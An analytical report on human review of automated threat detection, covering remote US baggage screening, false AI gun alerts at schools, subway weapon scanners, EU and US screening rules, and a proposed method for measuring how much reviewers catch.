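The reviewer can also be on another continent. Passengers who land in the United States and connect to another flight normally have to collect their checked bags, take them through customs and check them in again. Under the International Remote Baggage Screening programme, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers look at X-ray images of the bags while the aircraft is still in the air. Bags they clear go straight to the connecting flight.

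The programme began with an American Airlines route from Sydney to Los Angeles, which CBP expected to start on 9 April 2025 (Passenger Terminal Today, 2025). The service from Incheon Airport, near Seoul, to Atlanta followed in August. CAPA's *Korean Air and Delta expand Seamless Baggage Transfer service* (2026) gives April 2026 as the start date for flights from Incheon to Minneapolis and Detroit, and 23 June for those to Seattle and Los Angeles. The programme also covers flights from London Heathrow to Dallas and from Doha to New York, according to Vasile's *CBP Expands ‘Remote’ Baggage Screening at JFK*.

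Screening at the departure airport protects the aircraft carrying the bag, because staff there can still keep the bag off the flight. A review in mid-flight comes too late for that, but the American review helps protect the connecting flight and also serves customs. HSToday's *CBP Expands Remote Baggage Screening Partnership With Qatar Airways at JFK Airport* quotes a CBP official who lists keeping out illicit items among the review's purposes. An officer may therefore refer a bag for something that was safe to fly with.

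Public descriptions differ on who looks at the images. Most mention only CBP. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory that helped build the system, also mentions TSA officers in *International Remote Baggage Screening*. Passenger Terminal Today's *Incheon begins remote baggage screening on flights to Los Angeles and Seattle* places the reviewers at the arrival airport.

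CBP said at the launch that the programme did not change TSA's screening requirements, yet bags on the Sydney routes continue to their connecting flights without another screening on the ground, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Trials Allowing International Passengers To Bypass Bag Re-Check*. United Airlines says that CBP, TSA and the airline work together on the bags during the flight, so the image review may count as the American screening.

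Time pressure should be much lower than at a checkpoint, because a flight from Seoul to the American west coast takes around ten hours and officers don't have to keep a belt moving. The workload is also modest. The Los Angeles and Seattle routes carried 421,000 passengers in 2025, nearly a third of whom transferred to other US cities, according to *No more baggage claim* (Jhoo, 2026). With one checked bag per transfer passenger, that is at most about 385 bags a day. At 20 seconds per image, one officer could view them all in a little over two hours. CBP hasn't said how long its officers spend on an image.

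### What the software does

A Smiths Detection platform sends images from the CT scanners at Incheon's Terminal 2, along with data about each bag, to CBP in a standard file format. People still review the images, although the supplier's announcement, carried in ASDNews' *Smiths Detection Delivers Fully Automated International* (2026), describes the system as fully automated. That description fits the transfer of images and the routing of cleared bags.

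Detection software may also help review the images. An earlier pilot sent images of bags on selected flights to an American command centre before the flights arrived. PNNL's *Non-Intrusive Inspection and Detection for Border Security* (2021) explains that the laboratory and its partners developed an open data format so that the pilot could use the best available threat-recognition algorithms. An open format lets the receiving country run its own software on the images instead of depending on the scanner maker's.

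Outsiders can't tell from the public accounts whether CBP now does this or whether its officers see the alarms from the scanner in Incheon. They also can't tell whether an officer views every image or only those that software has selected, which would be alarm-only viewing. They therefore don't know how much of the detection depends on people.

### Time saved and threats found

Estimates of the time saved vary widely. Passenger Terminal Today gives 20 minutes as the maximum saving for Incheon passengers, while Jhoo gives it as the minimum. United claims savings of up to 45 minutes on its Sydney route. A CBP official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Cloud Modernization Fuels AI, Screening Capabilities at CBP* expects savings of 25 to 40 minutes per passenger as the programme grows. The figures come from organisations that run or promote the service, and none comes with an explanation of how it was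 measured. Skipping the baggage hall must save some time, but the amount probably depends on the airport and the time of day.

No detection results appear to be public. PNNL (2026) reported in August that bags go directly to the next flight unless CBP refers them for inspection, but it did not say how many are referred. In its statement on the Doha route, CBP promises stronger enforcement but also gives no figures.

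Even a count of the bags officers referred, and of how many of those contained something that should not have been in the hold, would be useful. Bags reach the American reviewers only after the departure airport has let them onto the aircraft, so any explosive they found would be one the scanner, the first screeners or the search team had missed. Few other screening programmes have a second group of people routinely review images that another country has already cleared.

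## Incidents in which people reviewed AI weapon alerts

Remote reviewers also help decide whether armed police go to a school. Several American companies sell software that searches live security camera video for guns. When the software flags an object, a person checks the image before anyone calls the police. The check resembles remote baggage screening, but a false alarm at a school can lead police to point guns at a teenager, while one at an airport usually leads an officer to open a bag.

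Four of Maryland's 24 school systems used AI weapon detection software in 2025, according to the *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) by the Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency. The agency says a person must verify every alert because no system is always right. School security staff usually verify alerts, and some vendors sell this as an extra service.

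In baggage terms, this is alarm-only viewing, so reviewers can stop a false alarm but can't find a gun that the software missed.

### Kenwood High School: police respond to a cancelled alert

Baltimore County Public Schools introduced software from Omnilert, a Virginia security company, in 2023. Omnilert's staff look at objects that score above a set threshold before passing them to the district, according to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). The district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and some other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only for information, according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

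On 20 October 2025, a camera at Kenwood High School recorded a 16-year-old eating crisps while he waited with three friends for a ride home. The table follows the district's timeline, except for the dispatch time, which comes from the students' legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the district an alert |
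| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, officers came with guns drawn. Body-camera footage shows them handcuffing and searching the students, but the officers found no gun.

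The software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to the complaint. Omnilert told CBS News (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*) that the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff verified and forwarded it within seconds. The district's reviewers recognised the mistake within two minutes, so the image was clear enough for a careful person to judge correctly.

The first decision, to forward the image, may still have been reasonable. Omnilert says it forwards anything that could be a firearm because missing a real one is the worst outcome. Forwarding a doubtful image does little harm as long as the next reviewer can cancel the alert and everyone acts on the cancellation.

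At Kenwood, the principal initially missed the text cancelling the alert, according to The Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal had opened a link in an earlier text, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the later cancellation. The principal tried to contact the safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

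The students allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot, which he forwarded to the police. A screenshot doesn't change when someone cancels the alert. The responding officers were also answering a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, so a dispatcher may have had no reason to check the alert's status.

The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the principal overrode the cancellation, while the district says she didn't know about it. If she didn't know, a clearer message might have stopped her, but if she disagreed with the reviewers, the district would need a rule about who may overrule them.

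The officers had one more chance to catch the error. Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that all the officers had photos of the boy with the crisps and that people "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". The students allege that the officers didn't examine the photo before drawing their guns. If so, automation bias only partly explains why, because the officers were also relying on a principal and a colleague who had passed on the warning.

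### How many people should receive an alert?

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The Maryland Center for School Safety reports that school systems send alerts to several people for redundancy. If one person misses a message about a real gun, another may see it. But each extra recipient could also overlook a cancellation and call the police.

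Even a very small chance that someone misses a cancellation matters when there are many alerts. Engel puts the county's false alerts at 12 a day, or about 8,800 in two years. If each went to 12 people besides the three reviewers, there would be about 105,000 chances to miss a cancellation. A lapse rate of one in 100,000 would produce about one incident like Kenwood in that time.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025. Training may help, but the district said it had also trained principals before switching the system on. The investigators couldn't confirm that earlier training because they received no attendance records.

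Changing the dispatch system would reduce the reliance on memory. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* proposes automatically logging cancellations in that system, requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. The committee represents the students, but its proposals address what went wrong well. They would work only if the caller mentioned the alert, because otherwise the dispatcher would hear only that a person had a weapon. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's related finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

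At first, the district's superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert said its system had operated as designed. These statements fairly describe the software and the official review, but not the response as a whole. After the students sued in November 2026, Omnilert apologised and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The district told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

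The students are Black, and the family of the boy with the crisps believes race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias in the software, which looks for objects and doesn't take a person's race into account. Someone would still have to compare false alarm rates to find out whether they are the same for people of different races. The finding about the software also doesn't show how the people who passed the alert on, or the officers who responded, judged the students.

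Police searched another of the county's schools, Parkville High, after an Omnilert alert in November 2025. They moved students during the search and found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Under the district's procedure, police should have come only if its reviewers had validated the alert. The public account is too brief to show whether the reviewers misjudged the image, validated it out of caution, or were bypassed again.

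### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after human reviewers approved a false gun alert. The alert was based on an image of a student in the hallway. The school uses software from ZeroEyes, which sends images of possible guns to employees at the company's monitoring centre. ZeroEyes hires people with military or police experience to review them.

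Police heard that a man in camouflage was holding a suspected weapon as if it were a shouldered rifle, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). An officer searched classrooms without finding him. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the object might be a band instrument. The officer found the student in the band room with a clarinet, dressed as a film character for a themed day.

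The student was also wearing a tactical vest, according to the police report cited in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025). His clothes and posture may have made the clarinet look more like a weapon to the reviewers, whose job was to rule out harmless objects. The AI and the reviewers both misidentified the clarinet as dangerous, as happened with some of the harmless bags at the Chinese airport.

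ZeroEyes' co-founder Sam Alaimo defended the decision, telling The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He added that it was better to send police than not to. The superintendent also said the safety system had worked as intended. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, objected that a reviewer will tend to call an object a weapon after being told that a computer has detected a gun and that seconds may matter.

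Alaimo and Marlow largely agree on how reviewers behave but disagree about whether the threshold is right, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as a needless lockdown, a reviewer should forward any image with more than about a one-in-1,000 chance of showing a gun. If it is only 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to about one in 20. ZeroEyes' threshold makes sense if a false alert causes little harm, but less sense if it may lead armed officers to confront a child.

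Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned of alarm fatigue, which is similar to the cry-wolf effect among screeners. She also warned of the danger of armed police searching a school for a shooter.

The dispatchers' second look suggests a way to reduce the harm without raising the threshold. ZeroEyes can send a doubtful image at once, but someone should keep studying it while officers are on the way and pass on any doubts. A correction reached the officer at Lawton Chiles, but the reviewers' correction at Kenwood didn't reach the responders in time, even though the reviewers had ruled out a gun about 15 minutes before the dispatch.

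The school's letter to parents asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. The student told the officer that he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet. One parent complained to News 6 that the letter didn't mention the costume. The parent thought the system had worked correctly and said the omission had led people to joke about it.

### A gun that no reviewer saw

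In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville, then died from a self-inflicted wound. The school had Omnilert's software, but it didn't detect the handgun before the shooting. According to CNN reporting cited by The Washington Post, the gunman was too far from the cameras for the software to detect the weapon.

The failure was in the image, before human review could begin.

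In May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. Matthews reports that the student claims Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has ruled on the claim, but the Maryland Center for School Safety also notes the general limitation that video software can't identify a gun the camera can't see.

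### Walk-through scanners in the New York subway

Walk-through scanners can detect weapons under clothing or inside bags, which cameras can't. New York City tested Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in summer 2024. When a scanner alarms, an officer searches the person, similar to how automated decisions work in baggage screening.

Police released the results in October, after repeated requests from City & State (2024). The scanners performed 2,749 scans and raised 118 false alarms. Officers recovered 12 knives and no guns.

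If each knife set off one alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct. That share is much higher than would be expected for guns, because knives were fairly common, with about one found for every 229 scans. None of the alarms correctly detected a gun.

The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure". Mayor Eric Adams had earlier called it "very impressive", according to ArcaMax. The numbers don't show whether the scanners are good at finding guns, because there may have been none to find. If subway riders carried guns as often as officers find them on American air passengers, a trial of 2,749 scans would have only about a 2% chance of including one. Subway riders may well carry guns more often, but even at a rate of one in 900, there would be about a 5% chance of no gun in the trial.

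The workload is also hard to judge. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that the police didn't disclose how long each screening took, how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused a search. The trial averaged fewer than five scans per station per day, so it hardly tested how officers would handle alarms at rush hour.

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making deceptive claims about how well its scanners find weapons and ignore harmless belongings. Evolv settled the case, agreeing not to make unsupported claims about its products and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The company said the case concerned its past marketing, not the value of its scanners. The marketing still matters to schools, because a claim that scanners ignore harmless belongings affects how many staff they plan for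 searches.

### Why incidents don't give error rates

Reporters learn about a false alert when police arrive but seldom hear about one that a reviewer stops, so news reports make human review look worse at dismissing false alarms than it is. In Baltimore County, for example, Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software first flagged. Of the alerts that still reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

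That means about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the district and fewer than four led to a call. People probably did much of the filtering, but the published figure doesn't separate their decisions from any automatic filtering.

Both sides have simplified what these records show. The students allege that over 99% of the alerts were false. But an alert that doesn't need police isn't always a mistake, because some showed replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. Omnilert quotes the inspector general as saying in a radio interview that the system "works 100% of the time". That can't be a hit rate, because nobody knows how many guns passed the county's cameras without an alert.

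Reviewers' misses are even harder to find because nobody normally rechecks the image, as with alarms that screeners dismiss. The 96% could therefore include a few real guns, and the figure would look even better if a reviewer dismissed alerts too readily.

ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but it is hard to judge accuracy from that figure without the number of false alerts and missed guns. Seminole County, which includes Oviedo, pays $250,000 for the service. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown* that county officials declined to say whether the service had ever stopped a real threat.

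## What the rules require and how a reviewer's contribution could be measured

School districts largely decide for themselves how people review weapon alerts. Airports have less freedom, because aviation law specifies who must look at an X-ray image, for how long, and with which machines. Authorities mostly test the machines and the screeners separately, so an airport can meet every public requirement without knowing how many of the machine's errors its reviewers correct.

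### What a screener must view in Europe

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets out the detailed rules for EU airports. A screener must view each X-ray image of a cabin bag unless "auto clear" software analyses it instead. Staff must resolve every alarm to the screener's satisfaction before the bag proceeds.

EU law therefore doesn't guarantee that a person sees every cabin bag. The published text also doesn't specify whether looking at the image is enough to resolve an alarm. Much of the detail is in a separate decision, C(2015) 8005, which the Commission has not published. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), the parent law on aviation security, lets countries set stricter rules than the common ones if a risk assessment supports them. That may explain why some countries forbid on-screen dismissal of explosives alarms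 while others allow it.

The 20-minute limit on viewing images applies "normally", and only if the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The European Commission (2015) applies the same limit to hold baggage and cargo. The wording does not exempt quiet remote rooms.

The condition about flow matters more when reviewers see only the images that raise an alarm. At 450 bags an hour and a 5% false alarm rate, a reviewer serving one lane gets about 22 images an hour, which is hardly an uninterrupted flow. A reviewer serving 20 such lanes gets 450 an hour and would need the breaks.

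The latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), took effect in March 2026. It changes the rules on cargo, supplies and access to restricted areas, but not the chapters on cabin and hold baggage.

### How the AI Act reaches a baggage scanner

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers human oversight and names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people in charge can stay aware of this tendency in themselves. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The law firm Osborne Clarke has compiled the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

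Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't directly bind the makers of aviation security equipment. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI in products covered by aviation security law, and Article 14 is not one of them. The AI Act instead added a sentence to Regulation 300/2008 that requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes detailed rules for approving and using security equipment that contains AI.

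So the duty falls on the Commission, and the words "take into account" leave it a good deal of discretion. Scanner makers and airports have to meet requirements like those in Article 14 only once the Commission has written them into the equipment rules.

The July amendment delayed the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also brought forward the Commission's duty on security equipment, which has applied since 27 July 2026, six days earlier than planned. The Commission has no deadline for acting on this duty. A recital says only that laws of this kind will incorporate the requirements "in due course".

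When the Commission does so, it will need to handle the right to override carefully. Experiments with screeners favour automated decisions on explosives alarms because people override too many correct alarms. The right to override can be reconciled with automated decisions if an officer can reverse the machine's decision only after opening and searching the bag.

Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias also does little by itself, since screeners in the 2022 experiment missed most of the unmarked explosives despite knowing the software's error rates. A rule that made airports measure what their reviewers catch would be more useful than one that made airports warn them about automation bias.

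The same amendment may make such measurement easier. A new Article 60a lets EU countries allow trials of AI in these products under real conditions, to check whether the systems meet requirements that include human oversight. Before allowing trials, a country must adopt a framework with safeguards and notify the Commission. Trials must still comply with aviation security law.

### American rules and the Gold+ programme

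TSA publishes far less about how its officers must handle an image. US rules on "sensitive security information" restrict the release of screening procedures, screeners' test scores, equipment performance data and the images on a scanner's monitor. Outsiders can learn from an airport like Punta Gorda that officers dismiss alarms on screen, but they can't learn what standard officers must apply.

More is publicly known about who will employ the reviewers and run the machines. Twenty US airports already use private screeners under TSA's Screening Partnership Program. In May 2026 TSA introduced an expanded version called Gold+. Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines have signed up, and the agency plans to start there in 2027.

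The largest change concerns the equipment, which TSA owns under the older programme but contractors will manage under Gold+ (Bachelor, *Three Airports Join TSA's Privatized Gold+ Security Screening Program*, 2026). Under a draft work statement, contractors would supply "complete, turnkey solutions" that combine screening technology, its maintenance and a trained workforce, according to FedScoop. TSA will keep oversight and set the training standards, but it will not require particular "staffing levels or ratios" (Reason, *Airports Are Opting for Private Security Over the TSA*, 2026).

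TSA also promises AI tools that will increase capacity and shorten queues, but it did not specify how, according to NPR's *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports* (2026). One obvious way would be to have people review fewer images. A contractor paid to supply both the software and the staff would save money by doing that. With no required staffing ratio, fewer reviewers might also have to work faster. At the European checkpoint, detection fell during long sessions when images came quickly, so staffing decisions can affect detection as well as profit.

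The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), which represents 47,000 TSA officers, opposes the plan. In *TSA Union Vows to Fight New Privatization Push*, it objects that contractors would control the screening technology as well as the screening, and that the government is ignoring the lessons of the September 11 attacks. FedScoop reports that the union has since sued, alleging that TSA hid its plans from staff, Congress and airports. The union says it learned of Gold+ by accident, from a flier found at Orlando airport (AFGE).

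Reason, a libertarian magazine, replies that private screeners must meet TSA's training and background-check requirements and that they get paid during government shutdowns. It suggests that the union is more worried about jobs. The president's nominee to lead TSA told senators that current officers would be the first to be offered jobs at Gold+ airports.

Neither side offers detection figures. TSA could compare its own officers with the private screeners at the 20 airports, but the results would be secret. The union is right that control of the technology matters, because whoever sets the alarm threshold and decides which images people see largely decides how much human review can add. A possible advantage of having one contractor responsible for both the machine and the reviewers is that TSA could set a detection target for the two together, though public accounts of the programme don't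 mention one.

### What certification covers

European Union law requires screeners to be competent and, where appropriate, certified, and separately requires equipment to meet its specifications. These clauses don't set a standard for how well screeners and equipment work together. A later amendment strengthened the theoretical and practical tests for people who operate X-ray and explosives detection machines and made routine equipment tests compulsory, according to *EU adopts new aviation security Regulation*, a summary from ERA, an association of regional airlines.

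ECAC's laboratory evaluation covers the machine. According to slides published by ICAO, the manufacturer requests a test, ECAC assigns the equipment to a test centre, the centre tests it using a common method, and a management group endorses the report. ECAC then publishes the names of products that meet the standard.

Each entry on ECAC's list of weapon-recognition software names the configuration tested and a concept of operations (CONOPS), a document that describes how the equipment is meant to be used. None of the entries mentions a reviewer or a result for one. Bielby (2026) reports in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that the product is approved for "alarm-only screening workflows", but this approval isn't evidence that anyone has measured how often reviewers in such a workflow dismiss a correct alarm.

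American certification appears to be similar. The old Federal Aviation Administration criteria set minimum performance for the scanner alone.

Covert tests cover the machine, the reviewer and the search together. Under EU rules rewritten in February 2026, national authorities must now covertly test the screening of passengers and cabin baggage at every airport with more than 2 million passengers a year. Tests of hold baggage screening are optional and depend on a risk assessment, although no person sees inside most hold bags.

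A covert test shows whether the item got through, but not necessarily who missed it. The standard record has fields for findings and a compliance grade, but none for whether the machine alarmed or whether a reviewer dismissed the alarm. Recording both would take almost no extra effort.

Even then, the data would build up slowly. The European airport described earlier ran 1,184 covert tests in four years. A machine with a 90% hit rate would have missed about 118 of the items, so the reviewers' catch rate could be estimated only to within about nine percentage points. EU law requires samples large enough to support general conclusions but doesn't specify a number.

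### A test an airport could run

Threat image projection offers a faster way, because staff can find out in advance which projected items the software misses. An airport could run the test in four steps:

1. Staff project threats into stored images of harmless bags and run them through the software version the airport uses. The images on which it raises no alarm become seeded misses, and the others become seeded alarms.
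2. Reviewers get a random sample of real images that the machine cleared, with seeded misses mixed in. Any real bag they flag goes to a search as usual.
3. Away from the live lanes, two randomly chosen groups of screeners judge one set of stored images, including both kinds of seeded image. One group sees the software's frames and the other works unaided.
4. The system logs every alarm that a reviewer dismisses. Officers search a small random share of the dismissed bags anyway.

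The second step measures the catch rate on machine misses (*m*) under working conditions. Because officers open the flagged bags, it also measures the false alarm rate, which threat image projection normally does not.

The third step separates automation bias from difficulty. If reviewers with the software find 40% of the items it misses and unaided screeners find 55% of the same items, the software is lowering detection by 15 percentage points. If the unaided group also finds about 40%, the items are hard to spot. Both groups have to work with stored images because an airport can't switch off required software on live bags.

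The seeded alarms measure how many correct alarms reviewers accept (*c*). The log in the fourth step can't do this by itself, because nearly all unseeded alarms are false. The extra searches show whether reviewers are clearing real knives or other common items. If reviewers dismiss 18 alarms an hour in a lane and officers search one in 50 of those bags, they do one extra search about every three hours.

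At an airport with alarm-only viewing, the second step would show what the airport loses by not having people view cleared images. Suppose reviewers look at 18,500 real cleared images and find nothing. The rate of items they could have found is then probably below one in 6,000 images. If reviewers catch only 40% of what the software misses, the rate of all missed items could still be as high as one in 2,500.

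### How many seeded images it takes

The number of seeded misses needed to estimate a catch rate *m* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *m* × (1 − *m*) / *d*².

For a catch rate near 40% and a margin of five points, this gives 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 370. Comparing two groups requires a larger sample, and the last two rows of the table give the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

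| What the airport wants to know | Seeded misses |
|---|---|
| Catch rate near 40%, to within 10 points | About 90 |
| Catch rate near 40%, to within 5 points | About 370 |
| Catch rate near 40%, to within 2 points | About 2,300 |
| Whether the software lowers the catch rate from 50% to 40% | About 385 per group |
| Whether the software lowers the catch rate from 45% to 40% | About 1,530 per group |

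These numbers assume that every judgment is independent. They are too low if many people judge the same few images, because one unusually hard item then counts many times. If *k* people see each image and ρ is the correlation between their results on it, the airport needs

1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ

times as many judgments. With a modest correlation of 0.1, showing ten images to 37 people each would raise the requirement from 370 to about 1,700. Showing each image to only two people would raise it to about 410. That was the weakness of the 2022 experiment, with its four unmarked explosives per group. Differences between screeners matter in the same way, so it is better to spread the images over many people.

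The viewing time is modest. Showing screeners 370 seeded misses requires 18,500 images if the misses make up 2% of them. At 8.7 images a minute, the average in the four-month checkpoint study, that takes about 35 hours, or less than an hour each for 40 screeners. Even the most demanding comparison in the table would take each of 40 screeners in a group under four hours.

Preparing the images takes more effort, and that effort grows as the software improves. To collect 370 misses, staff would have to prepare about 1,500 projected images for a machine with a 75% hit rate, 3,700 at 90% and 9,250 at 96%.

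Busy airports already produce enough of them. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues projected about 300,000 items a year. Software with a 90% hit rate would have missed some 30,000 of those, or 370 every four or five days. The airport had no such software at the time. An airport that has it would mainly need its projection system to run each altered image through the detection software and store the result.

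Where screeners can dismiss alarms, that record would be even more valuable for *c*. If the machine has a 90% hit rate, an error of five points in *m* changes the team's estimated hit rate by only half a point, while the same error in *c* changes it by 4.5 points. An airport that measures only what reviewers find in cleared bags would therefore measure the smaller part of their effect. Reducing the uncertainty that *c* adds to the team's estimated hit rate to half a point would take about 11,200 seeded alarms if reviewers accept around 90% of them.

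### Secrecy, odd-looking images and reviewers who notice

The first obstacle to measuring a reviewer's contribution is that the results may be secret. European Union law classifies the Commission's inspection reports and any detailed security measures that contain sensitive information. There is good reason for this secrecy, because a collection of images that an airport's software fails to flag would help anyone trying to get something past it. Few people should have access to such a collection, and staff should store it securely.

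The conclusions are less sensitive than the images, so an authority could publish the difference in hit rates between aided and unaided screeners without giving either group's rate, or publish pooled results from several airports. It could also appoint the analysts. The EU already requires that government auditors have no contractual or financial ties to the airport they inspect, and a similar rule would suit this test because vendors, contractors and airports all have an interest in the outcome.

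Artificial-looking images are a larger problem here than in ordinary threat image projection. The software may miss some projected items only because merging them into the bag image distorted it. Testing reviewers on the software's misses would then favor the worst composites, some of which are easier for people to spot, so the measured catch rate would be too high. Experts who don't know the software's verdicts could remove visibly faulty images beforehand. Staff could also pack some test bags with real items and scan them. If reviewers do much better on the projected misses than on the scanned ones, the airport should rely on the scanned results.

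A sudden run of threats in unmarked images would also make reviewers search harder, as the newly trained TSA officers did after a block with frequent targets. The airport can avoid this by replacing some of its usual projections with test items instead of adding more. It still has to tell reviewers when an item was a projection, because officers would otherwise search a passenger's bag for something that isn't there. Reviewers learn from each message about an unmarked item that the software misses things, so analysts should check whether catch rates rise after the first few messages.

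If reviewers see only images that raised an alarm, the test is harder to disguise, because any image without a frame is unusual. An airport could solve this by always sending reviewers a small share of cleared images, perhaps one in 100, so that they come to expect them. At 450 bags an hour, that would add four or five images per lane each hour.
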